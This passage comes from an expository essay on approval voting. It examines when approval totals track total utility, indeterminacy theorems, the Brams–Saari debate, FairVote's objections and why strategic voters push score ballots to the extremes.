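The Borda count gives a candidate ranked r-th out of m candidates m − r points. A candidate's expected approvals therefore equal its Borda points divided by m − 1, so the candidate with the most Borda points also has the most expected approvals. In the running example, each voter approves one or two candidates with equal probability. B averages 70 approvals, A 60 and C 20, which are half their Borda totals.

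This agrees with the earlier derivation when a voter's utilities are evenly spaced, because a uniform threshold is then equally likely to fall in any of the m − 1 gaps. When they aren't, the two models can recover different information. Suppose B were worth 0.01 to the sixty voters instead of 0.8. With uniform thresholds, B would average 40.6 yeses and A would win. With random numbers of approvals, B would still average 70 and win, because the totals would depend only on the rankings. The detail in the total depends on how voters decide where to stop approving. If they decide without regard to how much they like the candidates, adding up their ballots can't recover the intensity of their preferences.

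Other ways of choosing how many candidates to approve lead to other rules. If everyone approves one candidate, the result is vote-for-one. In general, place r earns a score equal to the probability that a voter approves at least r candidates. This makes the rule a positional method, which gives each place on a ranking a fixed number of points. In *Approval voting and positional voting methods*, Regenwetter and Tsetlin (2004) establish this connection for the size-independent model, in which the number of candidates a voter approves does not depend on how she ranks them. In the real approval and ranking data they examined, many elections had too few voters for a confident conclusion, but where the data allowed one, approval voting tended to agree with positional methods, especially the Borda count.

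MacIver presents the result as a curiosity and doubts that people choose how many candidates to approve in this way. The assumption might be about right with three or four candidates, but with more, MacIver expects most voters to approve either very few or nearly all of them.

A little bunching of that kind could even help, because the Borda count isn't always the best way to estimate total utility from rankings. Pivato (2016), in *Asymptotic utilitarianism in scoring rules*, calculates the best scores for seven candidates when utilities follow a bell curve. On a scale from 1 for first place to −1 for last, second place should get 0.56 and third 0.26, compared with 0.67 and 0.33 under Borda. The first and last places are further from their neighbours because a bell curve has few extreme values. Approval ballots would reproduce these scores on average if about 22 percent of voters approved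 one candidate, 22 percent approved six, and 13 to 15 percent approved each number in between. MacIver expects much sharper bunching than this.

The step from averages to winners also has a gap. MacIver assumes that the random choices cancel out in a large enough population, but they cancel only relative to a real difference between the candidates. Gehrlein (1981), in *Borda efficiency of constant scoring rules with large electorates*, studies an electorate with no such difference. Each voter is equally likely to hold any of the possible rankings, an assumption known as impartial culture, and votes for exactly k candidates. With three candidates and a very large electorate, vote-for-one picks the Borda winner about 76 percent of the time. More voters wouldn't improve on this, because the candidates' Borda totals differ only by chance, and these differences grow no faster than the random error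 in the votes.

Gehrlein proves that voting for k candidates does exactly as well as voting for m − k, and that voting for half of them does best. The agreement depends on the correlation between the lead that a voter's approvals give one candidate over another and the lead that her Borda points would give. From Gehrlein's formula, this correlation works out as

*√(3k(m − k)/(m² − 1)).*

When each voter approves k of m candidates, the correlation between the candidates' approval totals and their Borda totals rises with k(m − k), which is also the number of pairs that each ballot puts in order. With ten candidates, the correlation is 0.52 if voters approve one and 0.87 if they approve five. It is 0.75 for MacIver's voters, who each approve a random number of candidates, so under impartial culture a random number of approvals recovers less than a fixed five. With three candidates, MacIver's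 voters find the Borda winner 76 percent of the time, the same as under vote-for-one. Randomness in the ballots helps only when it reveals a lasting difference between the candidates.

### Pivato's theorems

The averaging argument so far treats the voters' utilities as fixed and the ballots as random. Pivato's more general theorem on approval voting, which the 2016 article calls the selection model, instead allows any approval ballots and treats the utilities behind them as random.

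In Pivato's model, each voter's utility for a candidate she approves is a random draw from one distribution, and her utility for a candidate she rejects is a random draw from another with a lower average. All the draws are independent. Each voter also has a multiplier for how much the election matters to her. The multipliers must be independent of one another and of the utilities, with the same average for everyone and a limit on their variance. If the best candidate's average utility also exceeds every other candidate's by at least some fixed amount, the probability that approval voting elects the utilitarian winner approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

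The proof replaces utilities with averages. Let g be the average utility of approved candidates and b the average utility of rejected ones. Guess that each voter's utility is g for everyone she approves and b for everyone she rejects. The guess is wrong for almost every individual voter, but the errors are independent and average zero, so in a large electorate they nearly cancel. If a share s of the voters approve a candidate, her average utility is close to

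*b + (g − b)s.*

Because g is larger than b, more approvals mean higher average utility. For example, if g is 0.8 and b is 0.2, a candidate with 60 percent approval should have an average utility of about 0.56, and a candidate with 50 percent approval should have about 0.5.

*Statistical utilitarianism* (Pivato 2013) gives an earlier version of the theorem and explains why approval voting needs its own treatment. On a divisive issue, one large group might like only a tenth of the options and strongly reject the others, while another group is fairly happy with 60 percent of them. Pivato's model for rankings can't describe such an electorate, because in it most voters like about the same number of options. The early version requires every approved candidate to have a positive utility and every rejected one a utility of zero or less. The 2016 version requires only that approved candidates be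 better on average.

In this theorem the lost detail cancels out rather than returning, because Pivato assumes that it is unrelated to which candidate a voter is judging. The running example breaks that assumption. If the sixty approve only A, everyone who rejects B rates B at 0.8, while everyone who rejects A rates A at 0. The count treats these rejections alike and elects A by 60 to 40, although B has more total utility. No number of extra voters would correct this. The theorem allows any pattern of ballots, even whole parties voting alike, but it doesn't cover electorates in which a large group rejects a second choice it likes almost as much as its favourite.

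Pivato's other theorem on approval voting, the threshold model, is closer to the derivation from random thresholds. A voter's threshold can depend on her own utilities, as it does under Weber's above-average rule. But each voter's utility for each candidate must be an independent draw from the same distribution. Pivato says the theorem therefore can't allow for the tendency of business owners to favour low taxes, or of people who want lower taxes to want less regulation too.

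That requirement also conflicts with the fixed gap between the best candidate and the rest. When all the candidates' utilities come from the same distribution, their averages move closer together as the electorate grows, so no fixed gap remains. Pivato makes this point about impartial culture in the article's discussion of rankings, where the near-equality of the candidates makes the choice of voting rule "somewhat superfluous", but it also applies to the threshold model.

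Without the gap, approval voting may not elect the utilitarian winner, the candidate with the most total utility, even in an enormous electorate. With three candidates, equal stakes, uniform thresholds, and utilities that are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, it elects that candidate only about 64 percent of the time, however many people vote. If everyone used a threshold of 0.5 instead, the figure would be about 76 percent. Little welfare is lost in these failures, since the loss per voter shrinks towards zero as the candidates' averages converge. The threshold theorem is therefore better understood as a claim that approval voting almost maximises welfare than as a claim that it finds the best candidate.

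Pivato proves a result of that kind for the selection model. Let δ be the largest acceptable loss of utility per voter, and let p be the acceptable risk of a greater loss. If neither distribution of utilities produces extreme values too often, approval voting meets both limits once the number of voters is at least the larger of C₁/p and C₂/(pδ²), where C₁ and C₂ are constants that depend on the utilities and on how much the stakes vary. When the second quantity is larger, halving the acceptable loss requires four times as many voters, and halving the acceptable risk requires twice as many.

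To give a sense of scale, the 2013 paper has a worked example, though it concerns voters who report numbers with errors and not voters who say yes or no. Utilities lie between −9 and 9, the reporting errors have a variance of 5, and the multipliers for the stakes have a variance of 1. Pivato wants a 99 percent chance that the winner's average utility is within 0.2 of the best possible, which is 1.1 percent of the scale. The required number of voters comes to

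*8 × (25 × 1 + 5)/(0.01 × 0.2²) = 600,000,*

where 25 is an upper limit on the average squared utility. The 2016 article replaces the 8 with four times the number of candidates. The requirement is then still 600,000 for two candidates but three million for ten.

These figures are safe upper limits on the number of voters an election needs, because they have to hold for errors of any shape. In a large electorate the average error closely follows a bell curve, so about 16,000 voters would be enough for two candidates. The ballots differ more seriously in what Pivato has to assume. For score voting, the 2016 article needs almost no conditions on the utilities themselves. Approval voting requires statistical assumptions about them because, as Pivato explains, an approval ballot shows only whether a voter's utility for each candidate is high or low, and nobody can estimate the total without knowing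 how high or low on average.

### Turning a score into a coin flip

Voters could preserve detail in the total by randomizing their own approvals. In *The problem with approval voting*, an online discussion, Gilson (2016) gives an example from the 2008 Republican primary. Gilson would have approved Rudy Giuliani and John McCain and rejected Rick Santorum and Mike Huckabee, but wouldn't have known what to do about Mitt Romney, who fell in between. William Waugh replied that a voter can use the score she would give a candidate as the probability of approving him. A voter who would give Romney 5 out of 10 flips a coin, and one who would give him 7 approves him with a 70 percent chance. Averaged over many such voters, approval totals approximate score totals.

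The arithmetic is correct, but it matters how the voter randomises. Suppose she rates two candidates 0.6 and 0.5 and approves each independently with probability equal to her rating. A fifth of the time she approves only the worse one, which is not a sincere ballot. She would do better to pick one random number between 0 and 1 and approve everyone whose rating is at least that high. This keeps each candidate's chance of approval the same, always produces a sincere ballot, and cuts the variance of her contribution to the better candidate's lead from 0.49 to 0.09. She then votes exactly like the voter with a uniform threshold.

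Warren Smith, a co-founder of the Center for Range Voting, which promotes score voting, answered that voters could do this but most don't, so approval and score elections produce very different results. He parodied Waugh's proposal by suggesting that a voter who can vote for only one candidate but approves of N, up to five, could imitate approval voting by voting for a random one of the N with probability N/5 and otherwise abstaining.

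Smith's recipe reproduces the approval result on average, although Clay Shentrup objected in the same discussion that it fails. In his example, 60 percent of voters approve two liberals and 40 percent approve one conservative, so the liberals' votes split 30 to 30 and the conservative wins. This leaves out the voters who stay at home under the recipe. Liberal voters turn out with probability 2/5 and conservative voters with probability 1/5, so each liberal candidate gets votes from 12 percent of the electorate and the conservative gets 8 percent. That strengthens Smith's point. Even vote-for-one could carry the same information as approval voting if people randomised in the right way, yet nobody would defend vote-for-one on those grounds.

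Smith offered no figures in the exchange, and the reply is decisive only against deliberate randomising. The averaging argument can work without it, provided that voters who feel the same about a candidate happen to set different approval thresholds, in the right proportions. Only measurements of actual thresholds can show whether they do.

### What the averaging requires

Approval totals will track total utility if there are many voters, their thresholds vary independently, a voter's threshold is unrelated to which candidate she favours, and one voter's 0-to-1 scale means about the same as another's. The number of voters needed depends on how close the race is, as the sampling errors show. If any of the other three conditions fails, adding voters cannot make up for it.

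The argument assumes that voters set their thresholds independently, but a scandal shortly before polling day could make everyone pickier at once. In the extreme case, the hundred voters in the running example share a single random threshold, uniform between 0 and 1. B still averages 88 yeses over many elections, but never gets exactly 88. If the threshold is 0.8 or lower, B beats A by 100 to 60. If it is higher, A beats B by 60 to 40. A therefore wins one election in five, and would do so even with a hundred million voters. In practice, thresholds would be less closely tied. Pivato acknowledges evidence that voters' preferences aren't independent and expects the theorems to hold if the correlations aren't too strong.

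Thresholds can also differ systematically between one candidate's supporters and another's. Suppose the sixty are hard to please and their thresholds fall evenly between 0.75 and 1. Each of them approves B with probability 0.2, so B averages 52 yeses and loses to A's 60. A larger electorate would not change this result, since with a hundred times as many voters B would still lose by an average of 5,200 to 6,000. Voters can also produce the same effect deliberately, because a voter who wants her favourite to beat a close rival has a reason to put her threshold between them.

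The last condition is that every voter has the same amount at stake, which the 0-to-1 scale assumes. Suppose the election matters four times as much to each of the sixty as to each of the forty. On a common scale, A's total becomes 240 and B's becomes 232, so A is the utilitarian winner, but the approval count still favours B by 88 to 60. Pivato's multipliers allow the stakes of individual voters to differ widely, but not the average stakes of the two candidates' supporters. Score ballots on a fixed scale would also elect B.

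## The case that yes-or-no ballots misreport the electorate

The averaging argument depends on voters setting different thresholds. Saari and Van Newenhizen, two mathematicians at Northwestern University, think this freedom disqualifies approval voting. In *The problem of indeterminacy in approval, multiple, and truncated voting systems*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1988) argue that if voters with fixed opinions can elect any of several candidates depending on where they stop approving, the result may reflect the stopping points more than the opinions. Saari had presented some unfavourable results about approval voting at a 1984 conference, and Steven Brams, its best-known advocate, asked whether the same techniques would reveal anything else. In *The Case Against Bullet, Approval and Plurality Voting*, Saari and Van Newenhizen (1985) recall that they began the work expecting approval voting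 to be better than most systems.

### Ten voters and three possible winners

Suppose four voters rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and three rank C over B over A. B beats A by 6 to 4 and C by 7 to 3, so B is the Condorcet winner. C beats A by 6 to 4. B also wins the Borda count, with 13 points to C's 9 and A's 8.

| Who approves a second choice as well as a first | A | B | C | Winner |
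|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 3 | 3 | A |
| Only the three who rank B first | 4 | 3 | 6 | C |
| Only the four who rank A first | 4 | 7 | 3 | B |
| Everybody | 4 | 10 | 6 | B |

Every ballot in the table is sincere, and no voter's ranking changes from row to row. Yet each of the three candidates wins at least once, including A, whom six of the ten voters like least.

With three candidates, each one gets a yes from everyone who ranks her first and a no from everyone who ranks her last, while those who rank her second could vote either way. B has three first places and seven second places, so B's total can be anything from 3 to 10. C's can be anything from 3 to 6. Nobody ranks A second, so A always gets 4.

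### What the theorem proves

Saari and Van Newenhizen call a voting method "completely indeterminate" if at least one set of voters' rankings can produce every possible order of finish (leaving ties aside), depending only on which permitted way of voting each voter chooses. They prove that, with three or more candidates, every method that offers voters a real choice of ways to have the same ranking counted is completely indeterminate. These methods include approval voting, score voting, cumulative voting (in which voters can pile several votes on one candidate or spread them out), and the Borda count if voters may leave their rankings unfinished.

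With three candidates, simple arithmetic shows that approval voting can produce any order of finish from the same set of rankings. In an electorate of sixty voters, with ten for each of the six possible rankings, every candidate has twenty first places and twenty second places. If all voters approve their first choice and some also approve their second, each candidate's total can be anything from 20 to 40, regardless of the other two totals. The general proof also starts from a perfect tie and shows that small changes in how people vote can move the totals away from it in every direction.

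The problem remains even when the electorate has a clear favourite. Suppose ten more voters, who all rank A over B over C, join the tied electorate. A now beats both rivals by 40 to 30, and B beats C by 40 to 30. A also leads on first places, with 30 against 20 each for B and C. But A's approvals can range from 30 to 50, B's from 20 to 50 and C's from 20 to 40. C can finish first with 40 approvals, ahead of B with 35 and A with 30, despite losing both pairwise contests.

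Saari and Van Newenhizen prove that such electorates exist for any pattern of pairwise majorities one cares to specify, and that vote-for-one can elect the Condorcet winner in some of them. They conclude that a Condorcet winner could win an approval election "only by accident". (Their own illustration has fifteen voters: six rank A over C over B, five rank B over C over A, and four rank C over B over A. They say that any outcome is attainable, which is nearly right. A over C over B isn't, because A always has 6 votes and B at least 5, which leaves no whole number for C. With thirty voters in the same proportions, that order is possible too.)

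The theorem shows what can happen, but not how often. The 1985 draft called these methods "stochastic", meaning random. The later term, "indeterminate", is better because the theorem involves no probabilities. A further theorem shows that the examples survive small changes in the electorate, but that doesn't make the odd outcomes likely. If each of the ten voters in the table flips a fair coin to decide whether to approve a second choice, B wins outright 82 percent of the time, C 5 percent, and A 0.1 percent, with ties making up the rest. "Only by accident" is a poor description of those odds. The critics' case depends on voters' approval thresholds falling in an unhelpful pattern.

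In *Voting, the Symmetric Group, and Representation Theory*, Daugherty, Eustis and colleagues (2007) compare approval voting with any positional method, such as the Borda count. They prove that for any approval margins between the candidates, and any separately chosen positional margins, infinitely many collections of rankings and approval thresholds produce both. The two results, in their words, "need not have anything in common".

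The proof splits the voters by how many candidates they approve. One group supplies the approval margins. The other group's approvals cancel out, but its rankings supply whatever the positional margins still lack. Seven voters are enough to show how this works:

- Two rank B over A over C and approve A and B.
- Two rank B over C over A and approve B and C.
- Two rank C over A over B and approve A and C.
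- One ranks A over C over B and approves only A.

The first six voters give each candidate four approvals, so the seventh decides the election, and A wins with five approvals to four each for B and C. But A loses both pairwise contests 4 to 3 and comes last in the Borda count, with 6 points to C's 7 and B's 8.

This works only because the voter who approves one candidate has a different ranking from those who approve two. Regenwetter and Tsetlin's size-independent model rules that out, so its approval totals match a positional method on average. Both results are correct, but they rest on different assumptions about what voters can do, and mathematics can't show which assumption is closer to real behaviour.

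### Responsiveness or indeterminacy

Brams, Fishburn and Samuel Merrill replied in the same issue of *Public Choice* with *The responsiveness of approval voting* (1988). They accept that the same set of rankings can produce different outcomes under approval voting, and call this a virtue. Voters who share a ranking may differ in how strongly they feel, and approval voting lets them show this by how far down the ranking they approve candidates. The Borda count, which Saari favours, has a single outcome for each set of rankings, but Brams, Fishburn and Merrill cite data from a then-recent election as evidence that strategic voters can easily manipulate it.

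Suppose each of the ten voters values their second choice at 0.1 on the 0-to-1 scale. Total utility is then 4 for A, 3.7 for B and 3.3 for C, so A is the utilitarian winner despite losing both pairwise contests. If everyone values their second choice at 0.5, B has the highest total, 6.5. If the three who rank B first value C at 0.9 and everyone else values their second choice at 0.1, C has the highest total, 5.7. On the welfare standard, a method that always elected B from these rankings would therefore sometimes be wrong.

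*Critical Strategies Under Approval Voting* (Brams and Sanver, 2005) makes this defence more exact by working out who can win when all ballots are sincere. A candidate is ruled out only if, for some rival, the voters who rank the rival first and the candidate last outnumber those who prefer the candidate to the rival. In the running example, this rules out C, since sixty voters rank A first and C last and only forty prefer C to A.

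The same condition rules out only candidates who couldn't be the utilitarian winner anyway. A voter who ranks the rival first and the candidate last adds one point to the rival's lead in total utility, while a voter who prefers the candidate to the rival can reduce that lead by at most one point. Conversely, if some set of sincere ballots elects a candidate, she has the highest total utility when voters value the candidates they approve at nearly 1 and the others at nearly 0. Ties aside, the candidates who can win an approval election are therefore exactly those who could be the utilitarian winner, given the rankings.

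That answers the complaint that the same *rankings* can produce different winners. Any method that takes account of intensity must allow this, including honest score voting, which is why the theorem covers it. The critics' stronger complaint is that the same *utilities* can produce different winners. In the running example, A or B wins depending on where the sixty set their thresholds, whereas honest score ballots would always elect B. The extra outcomes count as responsiveness only if thresholds follow utilities, and voters may not set them that way even though they can.

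Another answer, from Brams and Sanver, is that approval ballots collect information that neither rankings nor pairwise majorities contain, namely whom each voter finds acceptable. They want this to take precedence over electing a Condorcet or Borda winner. On that view, a candidate's total is accurate because it is the number of voters who find the candidate acceptable. But when they study strategy later in the same paper, they let voters draw the line somewhere other than between acceptable and unacceptable candidates to get a better result. If voters do that, the total no longer measures how many of them find the candidate acceptable.

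Their strategic analysis offers some comfort to anyone who wants the Condorcet winner elected. They prove that a candidate is the Condorcet winner exactly when some set of sincere ballots elects that candidate alone and no coalition can gain by changing its votes. In the ten-voter example, when everybody approves one candidate and A wins, the three who rank C first can also approve B and elect B, whom they prefer to A. When C wins, the four who rank A first can do the same. No group can gain by replacing B with another candidate if everyone outside the group who prefers B to that candidate approves B and not the other.

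But voters may fail to coordinate. In another of their examples, three of seven voters approve only their shared favourite. The other four all rank that candidate last, but each approves a different alternative. The candidate wins with three votes, while the alternatives get one each, and none of the four voters can prevent this by changing only their own ballot.

Neither side persuaded the other. The two critics responded, also in 1988, that their opponents had praised responsiveness without weighing it against its drawbacks. They added that most possible electorates are indeterminate, that small differences in how people fill in their ballots can change the winner, and that a small maverick group can therefore decide an election. They suggested renaming approval voting the "Unsophisticated Voter System".

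The claim about most electorates depends on which electorates one counts. If all rankings are about equally common, about a sixth of the voters rank any given rival first and any given candidate last, while half prefer the candidate to the rival, so any candidate can win. An electorate with two large hostile camps has fewer possible outcomes. In the seven-voter example, the lone voter decides the result only because the other six leave a tie, and a single voter can break a tie under almost any method.

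In *Which is better*, Saari (2006) welcomed Brams and Sanver's proof as "belated agreement" with the 1988 theorem, but insisted that voters can all vote sincerely and still elect someone they don't want.

### Errors that more voters don't remove

If voters' approval thresholds don't follow their utilities closely, a large electorate corrects only some of the resulting errors. Individual quirks, which statisticians call noise, cancel out across many voters, but bias pushes in a consistent direction and stays as large in proportion to the electorate when more people vote.

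In the running example, B wins only if more than a third of the sixty approve B as well as A. Suppose each of them does so with probability 0.3, because most save their approval for candidates they value above 0.8. With a hundred voters, B still wins about 24 percent of the time by luck. With the same proportions, B wins about 3.5 percent of the time with a thousand voters and almost never with ten thousand. B has far more total utility than A in every case, so a larger electorate makes the better result less likely by reducing the role of luck without correcting the bias. By the majority standard, A is the right winner, and the danger is instead that voters set their approval thresholds low enough that B wins.

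Bias can also make approval voting fail both standards at once, when one camp approves candidates more readily than the other. FairVote, an American group that campaigns for ranked ballots, gives an example with ten voters in *Why Approval Voting is Unworkable in Contested Elections* (2011). Seven like Jill best, three like Jack best, and nobody much likes Harry. Five of Jill's supporters can tolerate Jack and approve him too. Jack's three supporters could also tolerate Jill but approve only Jack, so he wins 8 to 7.

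If all ten value the other camp's candidate at 0.5 and Harry at 0, Jill has more total utility, 8.5 to 6.5, as well as a 7 to 3 majority. Jack would still win, even if ten million people voted in these proportions. He can win only because Jill's supporters approve the other camp's candidate at a higher rate than his do. If the rates were equal, Jill would lead by four votes at a rate of zero, and her lead would shrink as the rate rose but disappear only if everybody approved both.

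Thresholds that move together cause a related problem, since a shift that affects everybody in one election can't cancel out within it. Even weak correlation matters in a close race. If the sixty value B at 0.4, B is barely ahead on total utility, but a thousand voters with independent, uniform thresholds still elect B almost every time. Now suppose that the decisions of any two voters in the larger camp about B have a correlation of 0.05. However many people vote, the share of that camp approving B will vary between elections with a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points around its 40 percent average. If those swings follow a bell curve, the share falls below a third, and A wins, in about 27 percent of elections.

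### Preferences with more than two levels

Approval voting's cleanest theorems depend on the assumption that voters have dichotomous preferences. Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, calls such preferences "contrived" and empirically unlikely, and argues that under more plausible assumptions, undesirable features replace the method's virtues.

The guarantee that the Condorcet winner wins no longer holds if voters even slightly prefer one candidate to another within the same group. Suppose sixty voters like A and B equally and dislike C, while forty like only B. B is the Condorcet winner and gets 100 approvals to A's 60. Now suppose B is worth 0.99 to the sixty, while A is still worth 1. A becomes the Condorcet winner, by 60 to 40, but B still wins by 100 approvals to 60 if the sixty keep approving both. The sixty also now have two sensible ballots instead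 of one, and if they all approve only A, A wins.

This is a serious failure on the majority standard, but electing B is still clearly better for welfare, since B's total utility is 99.4 and A's is 60. If voters keep their thresholds in the wide gap, the welfare guarantee weakens gradually as preferences move away from two groups, but the majority guarantee can disappear at once.

Niemi's more fundamental objection is that having several sincere ballots "almost begs voters to behave strategically", because a voter who must choose among them will ask which one would help her most. Lehtinen, in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting*, notes that others had claimed approval voting makes strategic voting unnecessary, since voters rarely have reason to approve a candidate while rejecting one they like better. Niemi also identifies a condition under which Condorcet winners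 may always win, but it sometimes requires people to vote for candidates they disapprove of.

A voter who approves only her favourite in order to defeat a close second choice has cast a sincere ballot in the technical sense, because she hasn't misreported her ranking. But anyone who reads her ballot as a list of the candidates she finds acceptable will be misled.

### What a "no" means

A missing yes is even harder to interpret. The voter may reject the candidate, have no strong feeling either way, or know nothing about her.

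Voters are more likely to be uninformed about some of the options when a ballot is long. In participatory budgeting, residents vote on which local projects to fund, and Warsaw's 2023 ballot had 138 of them. Rey and Maly (2023), in *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting*, warn researchers never to assume that ballots represent voters' preferences. People may vote strategically, and even those who try to be truthful may be unable to work out and report all their preferences. Few residents can have formed an opinion on all 138 projects, so many of the noes probably show only that the voter never considered the project.

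An election's outcome can depend on which candidates voters have heard of. Suppose 45 of 100 voters approve a well-known candidate. Only 40 have heard of a newcomer, and 30 of them approve her, so she loses 45 to 30. Pivato's selection model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the average value voters place on a candidate they reject is about the same for every candidate. If approved candidates are worth 0.8 on average and rejected ones 0.2, Pivato's formula gives the well-known candidate an average value of 0.47 and the newcomer 0.38. But if the other 60 voters would judge the newcomer as the 40 do once they knew her, her true average is 0.65.

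Defenders of approval ballots can reasonably answer that counting ignorance as a no is a sensible safeguard, because people shouldn't have to accept a winner most of them have never heard of. Finer ballots don't necessarily solve the problem, since a blank on a score ballot or a name missing from a ranking is just as ambiguous, and officials still have to decide how to count it. A "no opinion" box would help more than a longer scale.

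### The campaigners' dispute

FairVote objects mainly that approval voting violates later-no-harm, the condition that supporting a second candidate can never cause a voter's favourite to lose. It argues that voters will notice this danger and approve only one candidate, making approval elections much like vote-for-one elections. FairVote prefers instant-runoff voting, which counts a voter's second choice only after her first is eliminated.

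It is undisputed mathematically that an extra approval can defeat a voter's favourite and that a candidate whom a majority ranks first can lose, as Jill does. Whether voters respond by withholding approvals, and whether this makes the method unworkable, are empirical questions. FairVote also wrote in 2011 that no government used approval voting. Fargo, North Dakota, and St. Louis have since adopted it for mayoral elections, though North Dakota banned the method in 2025.

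Most of the evidence in FairVote's *New Lessons from Problems with Approval Voting in Practice* comes from small or informal elections. One is a poll on the 2016 presidential race by the Independent Party of Oregon, in which 488 of 1,549 voters approved Bernie Sanders and 469 approved Donald Trump. FairVote points out that 24 people approved both and that, if 19 of them preferred Trump, they helped to defeat their own favourite. (If those 19 had dropped Sanders, the result would have been a tie, so it would have taken 20 to elect Trump.)

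There is a bigger gap in the same figures: 41 percent of the voters left no record of which leader they preferred. Since 933 people approved at least one of the two leaders, 616 approved neither, and another 24 approved both. FairVote infers that Sanders would have won a runoff easily, because about 60 percent of his supporters also approved someone else, against 24 percent of Trump's. That is plausible, but it's a guess about preferences the ballots didn't record, so it is better evidence of missing information than of strategic voting.

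Another of FairVote's cases is weaker. In July 2016, the Independent Voter Network asked nearly 32,000 people to vote for one presidential candidate and then to vote again by approval. Gary Johnson led Jill Stein by 35 percent to 31 in the first vote, but Stein led by 49 to 47 in the second. FairVote suggests that Johnson may have lost the second vote because some of his supporters also approved Stein. But 12 percent of respondents had written in another name in the first vote, and no write-ins were reported in the second. Those respondents' approvals alone could account for Stein's two-point lead. The poll also can't show which of the two a majority preferred, so it's unclear which result was more accurate.

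FairVote also compares student elections at Dartmouth College. Winners averaged 1,073 votes in six instant-runoff elections and 808 in the five approval elections that followed. But the instant-runoff average uses final-round totals, which include votes transferred from eliminated candidates, so it would normally be higher even if students supported the winners equally under both systems. Turnout and the number of candidates may also have differed.

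By contrast, FairVote reports that nearly nine in ten voters in contested American mayoral races with ranked ballots list a second choice, which is good evidence of what people are willing to write down. But Shentrup's test judges expressiveness by who gets elected, so a ranking helps only if the count uses it. If a voter's first choice reaches the final round, officials never count her lower rankings.

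Later-no-harm has a drawback for the same reason. In Saari and Van Newenhizen's fifteen-voter example, C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 9 to 6 and B by 10 to 5. But C has the fewest first-place votes, so an instant runoff eliminates C first, and B then beats A by 9 to 6. The six voters who rank A first get their last choice. If two of them had ranked C above A, C would have won, so ranking their favourite first hurt them. Under approval voting, the six could have elected C by approving both A and C.

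## The case that finer ballots add little once voters are strategic

If everyone scores honestly, B always wins in the running example. But the sixty voters who like A best can see that giving B an honest 8 might make A lose, and they can give B a 0 instead. If enough of them do, the longer scale makes no difference. The third view of approval ballots starts from the fact that voters may not report everything a ballot lets them express.

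### When an extra approval helps

A voter who cares only about who wins can ignore every case in which her ballot changes nothing. Let p_ab be the chance, as she sees it, that candidates a and b finish so close for first place that one vote decides between them. An approval for a then replaces b with a, which is worth u(a) − u(b) to her. Over all rivals,

*expected gain from approving a = Σ p_ab [u(a) − u(b)],*

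and she should approve a when the sum is positive. Lehtinen (2008), in *The welfare consequences of strategic behaviour under approval and plurality voting*, takes this formula from Samuel Merrill's work.

If she thinks every pair is equally likely to be close, each p_ab equals the same number p. With m candidates, the sum is p × m × [u(a) − her average utility], so she should follow Weber's rule and approve exactly the candidates who are above average for her. Lehtinen classes the rule as sincere behaviour because it requires no guess about other voters.

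Polls make some races look likelier than others. In general, she should approve a if u(a) is higher than a weighted average of the rivals' utilities, where each rival's weight is the chance of a close race with a. With three candidates, she always approves her favourite and never her least-liked, so only the middle candidate is in doubt. She should approve that candidate if

*u(middle) > p(middle, favourite) / [p(middle, favourite) + p(middle, worst)].*

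When the two races are equally likely, the threshold is 0.5. If a close race with her favourite is nine times as likely as one with her worst candidate, it rises to 0.9. The sixty value B at 0.8, so they should approve B unless a close race between A and B is at least four times as likely as one between B and C. (At exactly four times, they are indifferent.)

With four candidates, the weights can differ so much between candidates that the best ballot isn't sincere. For example, a voter might have utilities of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0 for A, B, C and D, and believe that the only possible ties are between A and B and between C and D. She should then reject B to help A and approve C to stop D, even though she prefers B to C.

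### Why a score voter goes to the ends of the scale

Suppose the same voter has a score ballot and gives s_a points to each candidate a. In a large electorate, her chance of turning a win for b into a win for a is roughly proportional to s_a − s_b. Her total expected gain is then

*Σ s_a × (expected gain from one point for a),*

and the gain from one point is the same sum that decided whether to approve. If the first point for a candidate helps her, so does the tenth. If the first one hurts, they all do.

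Each of the sixty voters has an honest score of 8 for B. If all close races have the same chance p, a point for B gains 0.8p against C and loses 0.2p against A, so it is worth 0.6p and B should get all ten points. If a close race between A and B is ten times as likely as the others, a point for B is a net loss of 1.2p and B should get none. An 8 is never better than both 10 and 0, and it matches them only when a point for B is worth nothing.

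On a 0-to-10 scale, a strategic voter's best score ballot is her best approval ballot with tens in place of ones. If everyone votes this way, each candidate's score total is ten times the approval total, and the winner is the same. This holds even if voters misread the polls, as long as their beliefs are the same under both ballots. The economists Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens drew the same conclusion in 1999 about a system in which voters grade candidates between 0 and 1.

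### The overstating theorem

Núñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, prove a theorem that extends this reasoning from one voter to whole elections. They call a ballot extremal if it treats at least two candidates differently and isn't a weighted average of other available ballots. On a 0-to-10 scale, the ballot (10, 8, 0) isn't extremal, because it is the average of four ballots marked (10, 10, 0) and one marked (10, 0, 0). The extremal ballots on this scale give every candidate either 0 or 10, with at least one of each, so they are approval ballots with 10 in place of 1.

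The theorem covers rules that add up a limited number of points per candidate. If two such rules have the same extremal ballots, apart from scale, they have equivalent equilibria in large elections, meaning the same likely winners and the same beliefs about close races. An equilibrium here is a set of ballots and beliefs in which every voter's ballot is best for her given the beliefs, and the beliefs fit the expected totals.

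Núñez and Laslier use a model of large elections by Roger Myerson and Robert Weber. Its assumptions are strong:

- Voters care only about who wins, and they all share the same estimates of which races are close.
- No voter's own ballot alters those estimates.
- A candidate with a lower expected total is far less likely to tie for first than one with a higher total, and three-way ties are rarer still.

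The main step of the proof resembles William Waugh's coin flip. Suppose that in some equilibrium a thousand like-minded voters all cast the ballot (10, 8, 0). Their gain from it is a weighted average of their gains from (10, 10, 0) and (10, 0, 0). Neither of those ballots can be better for them in equilibrium, so all three are equally good. If 800 of the voters switch to the first and 200 to the second, every candidate's total stays the same, so the voters' beliefs still match the totals and nobody has a reason to change. Any equilibrium with middle scores therefore has a corresponding equilibrium with the same totals in which voters give only top or bottom scores.

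The same theorem shows that cumulative voting is equivalent to vote-for-one. If a voter has two points, giving one each to A and B is the average of giving both to A and giving both to B.

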